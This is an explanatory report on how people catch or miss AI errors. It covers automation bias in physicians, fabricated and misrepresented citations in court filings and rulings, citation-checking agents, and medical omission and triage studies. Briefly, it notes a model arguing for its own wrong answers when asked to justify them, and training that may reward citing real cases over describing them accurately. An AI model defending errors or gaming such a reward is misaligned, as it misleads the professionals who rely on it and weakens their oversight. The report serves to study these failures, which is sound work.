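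The case for training users rests more on principle than on evidence. Every physician in Qazi's first trial had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's output, yet these physicians remained vulnerable to wrong answers. Because the trial had no untrained group, it can't show how much the course helped, so Bihorac is right to reject Ashoo's conclusion that the training made no difference.

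Showing people a model's uncertainty changes how confident they are in its answer, but does not always change what they do. To simulate a model that conveys its uncertainty, Steyvers and colleagues selected responses whose wording happened to match the model's internal probability. People's confidence in these responses better reflected whether the model was correct, but people were no more accurate when they answered multiple-choice questions themselves.

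A reader who knows nothing about the subject should still choose the model's answer, even when that answer is probably wrong. If a model has a 40% chance of being right on a question with four options, the other three share the remaining 60%, or 20% each on average. The display in these experiments showed participants which answers were doubtful, but they didn't know enough to find better ones. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, which is better than picking another option at random, but the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

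Showing physicians how accurate an AI's answers are likely to be can improve their diagnostic reasoning. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians trained in using AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases were deliberately wrong. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light with an accuracy rating averaged from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

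This trial is the best evidence that a display can change professionals' decisions as well as their stated caution. The traffic light probably caused most of the effect, because a general accuracy figure doesn't show which of six recommendations to check, but the trial didn't test the two cues separately. The trial may also overstate how well the method works, because the researchers wrote the errors deliberately and other models could probably recognise many of them. All three models may give a green light to a misconception that is common in training data.

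Showing the model's reasons has helped less. In Jabbour's study, clinicians who were shown biased predictions were accurate 61.7% of the time, and 63.9% when they also saw images marking the parts of the X-ray that the model had relied on. That difference could be due to chance.

### Answering first and asking for a second opinion

The finding that physicians defer more when they see a suggestion first supports the easy practice of writing down an answer before consulting the model. This at least preserves a record of evidence for a different answer. A lawyer who has noted "sale of goods, check the commercial code" will probably notice when the model's answer doesn't mention the code.

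The rule only helps people who can come up with a useful answer of their own. The lay people in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues all answered alone first, and they still usually ended up wrong when the model's first answer was wrong. An owner who writes "no idea, maybe five years?" gains no protection. Doing the work first also uses up some of the time the model was supposed to save.

Asking the model to check its own answers has weaker support. GPT-4's guidance on checking its answers didn't help Recchia's participants overall, and when the BCG consultants asked the model to justify its answers, it mostly gave more arguments for them. Randazzo and colleagues recommend checking facts outside the chat and using separate "judge agents" to criticise the output. The traffic-light trial gives this some support, since its ratings came from other models and users saw them without a conversation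 in which the original model could argue for its answer.

### When people reject good advice

Remedies that make people more suspicious of AI can also lead them to reject correct advice, which may be most of the advice they receive. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians six difficult cases and let half of them use GPT-4 alongside their usual references. Access to the model did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 alone outperformed them. The physicians left useful advice unused, but distrust may not be the only reason, because some may have asked the model the wrong questions.

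Physicians can also rate a good answer lower because of its source. In the study by Shekar and colleagues, physicians who knew which answers came from a model rated them well below the doctors' answers for accuracy and completeness, while a different group who didn't know rated the two about equally. But doctors also have a legal reason to agree with an AI. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* that they could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit if they disagree with it.

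Whether a reviewer improves on the model depends on both kinds of mistake. If the model is right with probability q, and the reviewer keeps a share k of its right answers and corrects a share c of its wrong ones, then

final accuracy = q · k + (1 − q) · c

In Recchia's experiment, the model was right 75% of the time. Participants kept about 82% of its right answers and corrected 37.5% of its wrong ones, so they were right 71% of the time. To match the model, they would have had to keep about 88% of its right answers. If the model were right 95% of the time and they corrected the same share of its errors, they would have to keep 98%. People might learn to trust a better model more, but they could reject very few of its right answers without doing worse than the model alone.

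Drawing on this kind of evidence, an August 2026 essay in *JAMA* argues that where AI alone consistently outperforms people alone, adding human reviewers to correct the AI's errors is likely to make the results worse, according to Medical Economics. The formula supports this for average accuracy when reviewers overrule the model too freely. But the formula counts all errors equally, and a reviewer who wrongly rejects several harmless recommendations may still be worth having if they also stop one fatal dose. Such a reviewer would do best to intervene rarely, when a mistake would be serious and they have knowledge the model lacks.

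## Fabricated and misrepresented authorities in court

A lawyer who accepts a wrong answer from a model may repeat it in a court filing. The other side has good reason to look for the mistake, and the judge may describe it in a public decision. AI errors that get past a professional are therefore unusually well documented in law.

The first case to become widely known was *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. The claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT because, they said, their research subscription gave them too little access to federal cases. Their brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist, with invented quotations. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the cases, the claimant's lawyers at first defended them and submitted what they said were copies of the opinions. ChatGPT had written those too, and they contained more false citations, according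 to *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes the judge as writing that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'"

*Mata* was not quite the first case. Charlotin lists a Brazilian lawyer whom a court fined that April over a submission written with ChatGPT, and an Australian who represented himself and cited fictitious authorities in May. (Lawyers call the cases and statutes they rely on authorities.)

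### Counting the cases

Charlotin started the database in April 2025 to find out whether fabrication was a problem for the courts. It held 206 decisions that July (MPR News, 2025) and 1,455 by 17 May 2026. The total reached 2,334 in late November, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on 12 October 2026, when it held 2,184 decisions. Of the 1,492 American decisions, 587 (roughly 40%) involved a lawyer and 885 (roughly 60%) involved people representing themselves. The lawyers' cases rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. These counts don't show which group makes more mistakes per filing, because nobody knows how many filings each group writes with AI.

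The database covers decisions in which a court discussed the use of AI in more than a passing remark and found or implied that someone had relied on fabricated material. Charlotin also includes some decisions in which the use of AI was only alleged. Outcomes range from warnings to fines, so the total is not a count of sanctions. The database misses fakes that nobody noticed and those that a judge noticed but did not write about. The entries seem fairly accurate. In October 2025, a writer for Stanford CIS checked 117 American entries listed as involving lawyers and found that two concerned people without a lawyer and one was a duplicate.

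Sources disagree about whether the problem is still growing. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) described a steady rise that was not yet correcting itself, but its chart shows the cumulative number of cases, which can't fall even if new cases become less frequent. Charlotin's quarterly counts for 2026 fell from 462 to 435 to 376, and the count for the unfinished fourth quarter was 117 when Robert's article appeared on 23 November. Charlotin attributes the decline to better models and tools.

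Part of this decline will probably disappear as he finds more decisions. The database grew by 150 decisions between 10 October and Robert's article, but only 117 are from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions must date from earlier quarters. Courts also tend to rule months after a filing, so the counts are slow to reflect changes in the tools.

Even a flat count would be fairly good news, because lawyers use AI much more than they did. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports an estimate by Stanford researchers that the share of complaints filed by lawyers in Santa Clara County, California, that show signs of AI assistance rose from about 5% in 2024 to about a third in 2026. The estimate depends on software that detects AI writing, which is unreliable on legal boilerplate, but an increase is plausible. Unless judges have become less inclined to write about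 fabrications, the average AI-assisted filing is now less likely to appear in the database.

Charlotin himself doesn't think there are many cases, "all things considered". In *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, the legal software company Clio compared about 955 documented American cases with roughly 40 million lawsuits filed since January 2023, or one in 41,000. That figure greatly underestimates how often AI leads to a false citation, because Clio counted only the fabrications that someone caught and divided them by all lawsuits, including the many in which nobody used AI.

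### Prosecutors, judges and arbitrators

In October 2025 the Stanford writer found no American prosecutors in the database. Six months later the Supreme Court of Georgia was considering a murder case in which a judge's ruling included a prosecutor's fabricated citations.

Hannah Payne, who was serving a life sentence, asked for a new trial. The prosecutor, Deborah Leslie, used AI to draft a proposed order for the judge to sign and her briefs opposing the request. The judge's order denying the new trial was largely Leslie's work, and it contained at least nine citations to cases that did not exist or did not support the point. The problem came to light on appeal, when the justices questioned Leslie about the citations (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). She said she did not believe her draft had contained them. The justices pointed out that her own briefs cited the same cases, and she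 later acknowledged that she had not checked the AI's citations.

In *Payne v. State* (2026), the court cancelled the order in an opinion by Justice Land and required the trial court to write a new one without help from either side. It also suspended Leslie from appearing before it for six months. It did not decide whether Payne should get a new trial, so the other side's errors set her appeal back a stage.

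Other prosecutors have made similar mistakes. Brinsa describes a finding by the US Justice Department's misconduct office about a federal prosecutor who filed invented quotations and misstated what cases had decided. The prosecutor then told the court that he had filed a draft by mistake, without mentioning AI. In Britain, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) listed 100 suspected and confirmed cases by late October. A senior Crown prosecutor there cited a non-existent case to the High Court. According to an extract in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026), the Guardian understood that the reference came from an AI response during an internet search, which suggests that lawyers can pick up fabricated cases without opening a chatbot.

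In an Indian insolvency case, the false authorities seem to have come from the tribunal itself. In August 2024, the tribunal admitted a bank's case to recover a debt from a company that had guaranteed a loan, relying on six precedents. An appeal tribunal listed all six in its own judgment and upheld the order without noticing anything wrong. In *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026), the judges of the Supreme Court of India looked up each one. Three did not exist, one paired a real citation with the wrong case name and an invented paragraph, and two were real cases with invented paragraphs. The bank said in an affidavit that its lawyers had not cited any of them.

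The Supreme Court set aside both tribunals' decisions in July 2026. It held that a ruling that relies on fabricated precedents is no decision at all, whether or not the precedents affected the outcome. This rule spares later courts from working out how much a fake case influenced a judge, which may be impossible. But it can be hard on the parties. The guarantee had a clause saying it would survive a merger, so the tribunal might well have reached the same result without the fake cases. The bank, which by its own account had done nothing wrong, had to start again from the application it had filed years earlier.

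The influence of the false citations was much clearer in Quebec. An arbitrator, a private judge chosen by the parties to a dispute, had to decide whether a contract could set its own limitation period when the province's general period is three years. He upheld the contract in August 2025. According to the law firm Gluckstein, the only authorities he cited for his legal reasoning were three cases, and the lawyers who looked up the citations found three unrelated judgments. The Quebec Superior Court annulled the award on 22 April 2026. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls this the first publicly reported annulment over AI-generated reasoning, and Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* describes it as apparently the first by a state court. The court held that arbitrators must make the decision themselves, but did not forbid them to use AI.

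The other side and the judge have a chance to catch a false citation in a brief before it affects anyone. A false citation in a judgment or award takes effect at once, and the losing party has to pay for a challenge to remove it. Courts and arbitrators normally write a ruling after the parties have finished arguing, so the lawyers may not see the citation until they have already lost.

### Five kinds of false citation

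Liu and colleagues at Princeton sorted the errors that courts had described into five kinds. The table illustrates them with invented examples from the dispute over the faulty machines. It also gives the share of each kind that an AI agent caught in a test described below, based on results in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson.

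| Kind of error | Example | What exposes it | Caught by a GPT-5 agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | A made-up New York ruling on late warranty claims | Database lookup | 100% |
| Wrong case name | A real volume and page number under another case's name | Database lookup | 97.1% |
| Wrong page reference | The right case, but the passage is three pages later | A copy with the official page numbers | 18.2% |
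| Misquotation | Words in quotation marks that the judge did not write | Searching the text of the opinion | 82.6% |
| Misrepresentation | A real case cited for a rule it does not contain | Reading the opinion | 84.0% |

A lookup catches only the first two kinds. It would have exposed four of the six precedents in the Indian case but missed the two real cases with invented paragraphs. Charlotin's entry for *Mata*, which people remember for its fake cases, lists seven misrepresentations alongside ten fabricated cases.

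Fake citations also become harder to check once courts have written about them. A judge who criticises a brief for citing nonexistent cases usually names them, and legal databases then publish the decision. A hurried lawyer who searches for one of those names could find a real decision that mentions it. The research service Lexis is adding a notice at the top of such decisions, warning that they contain "unverifiable citations that may be invalid", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

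Subtler errors appear to make up a growing share of the total. The US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit wrote in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law, as Calvert (2026) notes in *A Ceaseless Struggle*. Lawyers who have read about *Mata* may check only that each case exists, which would catch invented cases but miss false quotations and misstatements of law. Training may have a similar effect, because it is easier to reward a model automatically for citing real cases than for describing them correctly.

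Misrepresentations can also pass checks that lawyers generally trust. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* points out that a real case will pass a search in KeyCite, a Westlaw service that shows whether a decision is still good law. A quick skim may then confirm that the case is about a related area of law, making the citation seem even more credible.

### How often models get citations wrong

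Liu and colleagues gave 92 drafting requests, modelled on documents that had got people into trouble in court, to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. They then looked up more than 8,000 resulting citations. GPT-3.5 models got around 25% of citations wrong. The best of the GPT-4o models from mid-2024 got 1.23% wrong, but GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, got 6.57% wrong.

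These rates cover only non-existent cases and wrong case names, not misrepresentations. But requests modelled on failed filings may be harder than ordinary ones, so the rates may be higher than they would be for ordinary requests.

Newer models wrote more citations per document than older ones and chose less famous cases, so the increase from 1.23% to 6.57% does not necessarily reflect weaker legal knowledge in GPT-5.1. The typical case cited by GPT-3.5 had itself been cited more than 500 times, compared with as few as 105 for GPT-4o. An obscure case may suit an argument better than a famous one, but it appears less often in the training text, so the model is more likely to get its citation wrong. The reader is also less likely to recognise it.

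A low error rate per citation can still produce a high error rate per brief. If each citation is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that a brief with n citations contains at least one bad one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each citation has a 6.57% chance of being wrong and errors are independent, a brief with 20 citations has about a 74% chance of containing at least one wrong citation, and contains 1.3 on average. At an error rate of 1.23%, the chance is 22%. Reducing it to 5% would require an error rate of about 0.26%, or roughly one wrong citation in 390.

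The assumption that errors are independent is probably wrong. A model that does poorly on an obscure point of law is likely to make several errors in the same brief and none in the next. Suppose that half of all briefs contain no errors and the other half have an error rate of 13.1%, twice the average. Then 94% of the error-prone briefs contain at least one bad citation, but only 47% of all briefs do. Clustering helps a lawyer who checks a sample, because finding one bad citation suggests there are others. But if only one of 20 citations is bad, checking five at random will miss it three times out of four.

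In *LegalCiteBench*, Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) tested how well models cite cases from memory. They turned each of 1,000 American court opinions into legal questions and asked 21 models to list the cases the court had cited. No model scored above 7 out of 100. The test is harsher than legal research, since a model gets no credit for naming a different case that would have served just as well.

For 20 of the 21 models, more than 94% of the low-scoring answers named a specific case or citation, and very few expressed uncertainty. The models were instructed to list the relevant cases directly, which may have made them less likely to abstain.

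Chen and colleagues then told three small open models not to guess if they were uncertain of a citation. The share of bad answers that named an authority fell from 100% to 63% for a Llama model and from 90% to 70% for a Qwen model, but only from 100% to 98% for a Mistral model. The number of correct citations stayed close to zero. Such an instruction can prevent some fabrications, but it can't help the model find the cases the lawyer needs. Newer models may well follow it better, since abstention rates now differ widely between developers.

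Specialist research tools search a legal database and give the documents to a language model, which writes an answer based on them. This should make invented cases rarer, but the model can still misread a document or use the wrong one. According to UNC Law Library, a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues found that such tools hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33%. The tests covered older versions of the tools. The rates also can't be compared directly with the 6.57% for GPT-5.1, because Magesh and colleagues counted whole answers and treated real sources that did not support the claim as hallucinations. At 6.57% per citation, an answer with three citations would have an 18% chance of containing a bad one.

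Charlotin compared the past and present marketing of companies that sell these tools and found that most had overclaimed and later backtracked, at least implicitly, according to beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026). In April 2026 a federal appeals court considered the case of a lawyer who had used CoCounsel, an assistant sold with Westlaw, and warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted providers. Vaquill found a named tool in 117 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers. About 57 mention ChatGPT or a GPT model, and 30 to 40 mention a product made for lawyers. Calculating error rates from these counts would require knowing how often lawyers use each tool.

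The best current systems probably make fewer errors than GPT-5.1 and the older research tools did when tested. Leading models now recall many more facts correctly than those of a year ago, and the quarterly counts are consistent with that improvement. But people who can't afford a subscription are likely to use free models, and the ones that Liu and colleagues tested had not improved steadily.

### Software that checks citations

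To test whether AI could do the checking, Liu and colleagues collected 1,000 excerpts from appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had ChatGPT. They planted errors of all five kinds in half of the excerpts. They also added 300 statements that older language models had written about what a court had decided in a case.

The best checker was GPT-5 working as an agent, which could search legal databases and the web repeatedly before giving a verdict. It kept a list of every citation, quotation and legal claim in the excerpt, marked each as correct, false or pending, and updated the list after every search. It caught 82.8% of the errors overall, compared with 63.1% for GPT-5 without this search process. It also found more than ten genuine mistakes in the old briefs, such as a volume number of 216 that should have been 276.

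The agent did poorly on page references because free databases usually lack the official page numbers, which come from commercial publishers, so it had nothing to check them against. Incomplete coverage also causes false alarms. Among the correct citations in the test, 129 were missing from CourtListener, a free collection of American opinions. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 24% of them, and a smaller Qwen model flagged 66%, apparently treating a missing case as a fake one. People without a subscription face the same problem when they check a citation by hand. Canada has a free national database of judgments, so a court there can reasonably expect anyone to confirm that a case exists, though the database bars automated agents.

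False alarms are a serious problem. Only 47.6% of the passages that the GPT-5 agent flagged contained a planted error, even though about a quarter of the citations in the full dataset were bad. These figures imply that it flagged very roughly 30% of the sound citations. In a brief with 20 citations and GPT-5.1's error rate, it would raise about one correct alarm and five or six false ones. The estimate is crude because the agent flags passages, and one citation can produce several flags. Still, looking into six or seven alarms would be much less work for a lawyer than reading all 20 cases.

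The agent also needs a lot of computing. It averaged almost 17 steps per excerpt, though half of the excerpts had no more than two citations. It reached its 30-step limit on more than a third of the excerpts, sometimes after repeating failed searches. A higher limit would probably help, but the longest brief in the collection had more than 1,000 citations.

The 84.0% for misrepresentations deserves more caution than the results for non-existent cases. Of the 300 statements written by older models, 258 were false, so a checker that distrusted every statement would have caught all 258. The other misrepresentations came from changing the meaning of accurate sentences in good briefs, and the errors in real filings may be vaguer and harder to identify. Liu and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to real filings.

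*LegalCiteBench* gives another reason to be careful with such scores. When Chen and colleagues asked models whether a cited case was the right one, a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 91 out of 100 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70. The small model is very unlikely to know more law. It may have been more inclined to call a citation wrong, which would raise its score on a test with many wrong citations.

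### A correction that removed the quotation marks

A Delaware case from 2026 shows why misrepresentation is harder to catch than fabrication. In January, the plaintiffs in a dispute over legal fees filed a brief that their lawyer had revised with an AI tool. Five days later, the defendants told the court that the brief contained fictitious citations, invented quotations and false statements of law. The lawyer filed a corrected brief the next day. According to Vice Chancellor Lori Will's order in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (2026), he had removed the quotation marks around the false statements but left the statements in place.

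One of them concerned *Perconti v. Thornton Oil*, a real Delaware decision from 2002. The corrected brief still cited it for the idea that a company's managers usually have a financial interest aligned with the company's. Will read the case and found no support for that idea. The case is about someone using corporate funds for personal benefit.

Removing the quotation marks made the error much harder to detect. Before, anyone with a copy of the opinion could search for the quoted words and see within seconds that they were missing. Now a reader has to go through the whole opinion to establish that no passage expresses the idea. The case name and citation are correct, so looking up the case reveals no error. The idea also sounds like something a Delaware court might say, and the case is about a related subject.

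Whether a case supports a point is also more open to argument than whether it exists. The lawyer told the court that his authorities "are real" and that they supported his arguments. Lawyers often disagree in good faith about how far a decision extends, so a false description can pass for an ambitious reading. In *Mata* the defence of the fake cases failed when nobody could produce them. In Delaware the defendants had to write to the court again to explain what was still wrong with the corrected brief.

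The plaintiffs won the underlying dispute anyway. Brinsa reports that Will later ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 and that the lawyer accepted full responsibility. The false authorities evidently weren't needed for the result. Such errors can go unnoticed partly because a reader has little reason to open a cited case when the conclusion is right, or at least familiar.

Even a perfect citation checker would miss some serious mistakes. A brief for the owner of the faulty machines could quote section 213 accurately and never mention the shorter time limit for sales of goods. It would contain none of the five kinds of error, because its mistake is leaving out a statute. In a lawsuit, the supplier's lawyers would almost certainly point this out, but if the owner had asked a model for private advice, no opposing lawyer would be there to do so.

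## Errors in medical advice and diagnosis

Medical advice, like a legal brief, can be wrong because of what it leaves out, and the resulting harm may take months to appear.

### Why omissions are hard to see

Suppose a 62-year-old man tells a chatbot he feels tired and has anaemia from low iron. The answer could misstate a fact, such as the normal level of iron in the blood, or recommend something harmful, such as far too many iron tablets. It could also leave out a test or referral he needs, or misjudge the urgency, for example by telling him to wait until his next annual check-up to mention black stools, a possible sign of internal bleeding.

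The missing referral would probably be the hardest of these for him to notice. Low iron in a man of his age can come from a slowly bleeding bowel cancer, so doctors normally examine the gut for a source of bleeding. An answer about iron-rich foods and when to take tablets could be correct in every sentence without mentioning the need for that examination. He could check each sentence and still not notice the omission unless he already knew that low iron calls for one. The tablets might even raise his blood count, making the advice seem to have worked.

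A rater comparing two medical answers may notice that one leaves out a needed referral if the other includes it. If both leave it out, a reward model can't learn about the referral from that comparison.

*IatroBench* (2026) scored six models separately for harm by omission and harm by commission, which means recommending something inappropriate. Every model had a higher average score for omission. Llama 4 Maverick had the highest omission score, at 2.28, and scored 0.60 for commission. GPT-5.2 scored 1.13 for omission and 0.09 for commission, and Mistral Large scored 0.86 and 0.61. One would expect this pattern if safety training discourages dangerous statements more than it encourages complete ones, but six models can't establish the cause. The ranking also needs some caution, because a version of Claude Opus did the grading and Claude Opus had the lowest omission score.

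### Potential harm in specialist consultations

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed measurement of such errors. Researchers at Stanford, Harvard, UCSF and other institutions conducted the study and greatly expanded it in 2026. They drew 100 cases in ten specialties, including allergy and lung disease, from electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist about a patient. They changed details in the cases to protect privacy.

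For each case, eight language models proposed actions a doctor might take, some sensible and some not. The researchers merged duplicates and kept 4,249 actions, such as ordering a particular blood test. Three members of a panel of 29 board-certified physicians then scored each action from 1 (severely harmful) to 9 (severely harmful to leave out). Recommending an action rated 3 or lower is an error of commission, and failing to recommend one rated 7 or higher is an error of omission. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe.

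In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a serious reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab but wanted to continue treatment with it. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose, contacting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead, but giving three named drugs beforehand, slowing the infusion and checking her every 15 minutes. Wu and colleagues present this as the weaker answer, although its detail makes it look careful.

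Twenty recent language models and four specialised clinical tools gave advice with the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, so the worst system reduced the number of such cases by about a third and the best by more than 90%.

The main score combines precision, the share of a model's recommendations that experts considered appropriate, with recall, the share of appropriate actions that the model recommended. Both give mild, moderate and severe items weights of 1, 8 and 24. Suppose a case calls for one action that would be severely harmful to omit, two that would be moderately harmful to omit and four that would be mildly harmful to omit. The weights total 44. A plan that misses only the most important action has a recall of 20/44, or 45%,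 while one that misses only the four minor actions has a recall of 91%. Nearly all the models had lower recall than precision.

The specialised tools, which search medical literature and guidelines before answering, had the lowest error rates. Instructions to be complete improved the general-purpose models but made the specialised tools worse, possibly because the tools' developers had already written careful instructions. Some omissions therefore seem to result from how much a model tends to include rather than from missing medical knowledge.

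An earlier version of the study counted errors instead of affected cases. PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors* gives 11.8 severe errors per 100 cases for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 14.5 for GPT-5 and 40.1 for GPT-4o mini. These figures aren't comparable with the newer percentages because one case can contain several errors. All three models now have successors.

These numbers do not measure how often patients were injured. The grader was strict and often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor reading the answer might supply without prompting. The cases were also puzzling enough for a doctor to consult a specialist, though most were not urgent. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a physician-led evaluation that found 5 to 13% of chatbot answers to ordinary patient questions unsafe.

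### Doctors on the same cases

Wu and colleagues also gave the cases to 101 American physicians in general fields such as family medicine. Each wrote plans for six cases: two with conventional references, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource, including AI. The physicians' plans scored higher on average when AI was available, but still lower than plans from leading models alone.

Many physicians used GPT-5.4 very little. When they did consult it, they sent an average of 1.8 messages and often left its appropriate recommendations out of their plans. They also thought of appropriate actions that it had not suggested. Adding all of the model's recommendations to the physicians' own plans would have produced better scores than either the physicians or the model achieved.

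Part of the gap between physicians and models may come from how much each writes down. A model can list every precaution in seconds, while a busy doctor might give the same advice in person but leave it off a study form. But physicians without AI worked under the same conditions and scored lower than those who used it, so writing effort is unlikely to explain the benefit of assistance. Some of that difference could still come from which doctors chose to use AI, but the comparison by assigned group, which avoids this problem, also favoured AI.

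In earlier trials, physicians followed errors that researchers had planted in AI advice. In this trial, they more often failed to use good advice, so the final plan can still have omissions even when the tool is usually right.

### When members of the public use the model

Good answers from a model may help the public even less. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with 1,298 people in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a student who develops a very severe headache at the cinema. Participants imagined themselves as the patient, listed the conditions they suspected and chose what to do on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance.

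In one study, some participants consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while the rest used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. The models did well at naming a relevant condition when given the full medical scenarios directly, but the participants who used them did not do well at this task.

| Stage | Share of cases with a relevant condition |
|---|---|
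| The model reads the full scenario | 94.9% |
| The model mentions one while talking to a participant | 66% to 73% |
| The participant lists one in the final answer | Below 34.5% |

The models performed roughly 26 percentage points worse in conversation than when given the whole scenario. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with incomplete information, and participants added symptoms later in only seven of those. A doctor would ask about a stiff neck or sudden onset, but someone who doesn't know these matter may never mention them.

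At least another 34 points were lost between the conversation and the participant's answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they selected from the suggestions barely better than chance.

People without a chatbot had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition than people with one had. The two groups did not differ significantly in choosing what to do, which participants got right about 43% of the time overall. Even with the full scenario, the models' average accuracy on that task was only 56.3%.

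Small differences in wording could also lead to very different advice. Two participants described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar messages. One reply recommended emergency care, and the other recommended lying down in a dark room.

When Bean and colleagues replaced the human participants with patients simulated by a language model, 60.7% of the simulated patients identified a relevant condition. Their success on a scenario did not predict whether real people would succeed on it. A developer who tests only with simulated patients could therefore miss failures that occur with real people.

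The experiment took place in 2024, and its participants had no real symptoms. Newer models have more medical knowledge and may ask better questions. But more knowledge alone would have little effect on these results, since the models tested already named a relevant condition almost 95% of the time when they were given the facts.

### Tests of urgency

Triage, or judging how urgently a patient needs care, became a more pressing issue when OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions. ChatGPT Health had to recommend monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to an emergency department immediately.

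ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 33 of 64 responses (52%) to clear emergencies. It made the opposite mistake in 65% of responses to clearly non-urgent cases, mostly by recommending a scheduled doctor's visit. An unnecessary appointment wastes time and money, but a patient who waits a day in an emergency could die.

The 52% figure comes from four written cases of two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, ChatGPT Health never underestimated the urgency in 128 responses. These results suggest that it has difficulty with emergencies where the urgency depends on how an illness is developing, but the 52% figure isn't an estimate of how often it misses emergencies in general.

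Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, found that the answer format affected how often models underestimated urgency. They gave the same basic cases to six general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On the four emergency cases, the models underestimated urgency 17% of the time with the original prompts, which required a letter from A to D. When the researchers rewrote the cases as a patient might and let the models answer freely, the rate rose to 50%. When they used the same rewritten cases but required a letter, it was 21%.

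Every error in the free-text answers was advice to see a doctor the same day. For ketoacidosis without laboratory results, the models typically advised checking glucose and ketones immediately and going to an emergency department if the levels were high or the patient could not check them. The graders scored the main recommendation, so they put this advice in the 24-to-48-hour category. About 60% of all free-text answers made more urgent care depend on something the patient had to check or report, and 37% asked the patient a question. A single-message test cannot show what would happen after the patient replied.

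The replication weakens the 52% figure without showing that ChatGPT Health is safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested the kind of model behind ChatGPT Health, not the product itself, and relied on one physician to audit 24 answers. The asthma case without measurements remained a problem in every format. The auditing physician doubted that the patient, who could still speak in full sentences after four inhaler doses, necessarily needed to go to an emergency department at once. The physicians who wrote the original test thought he did, so part of the measured error rate reflects disagreement between doctors.

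Error rates vary considerably among newer models. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated urgency in 4.7% of answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 9.3% and Grok 4.1 in 13.3%. In high-risk cases the rates rose to 8%, 16% and 22%, but these figures are imprecise because they are based on only 50 answers per model. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, applied the ChatGPT Health test to OpenEvidence, a product for physicians, and found that its answers tended towards caution.

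A model's stated confidence may not reveal these errors. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) asked models to rate their confidence in each judgment. They reported high confidence in 95.6% of 1,665 ratings, including all 23 cases in which they underestimated an emergency.

### Details that shift the advice

Patients often mention details that have little or no bearing on what they should do, and researchers can add such details to see whether they change the answer. In some versions of the ChatGPT Health cases, family or friends played down the symptoms. Where doctors considered two levels of urgency reasonable, 13.3% of responses shifted to a different level with this reassurance, compared with 3.3% without it. Most of the shifted responses were still within the acceptable range, and the effect was not significant in clear cases, so the reassurance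 changed borderline judgments more than it caused dangerous errors.

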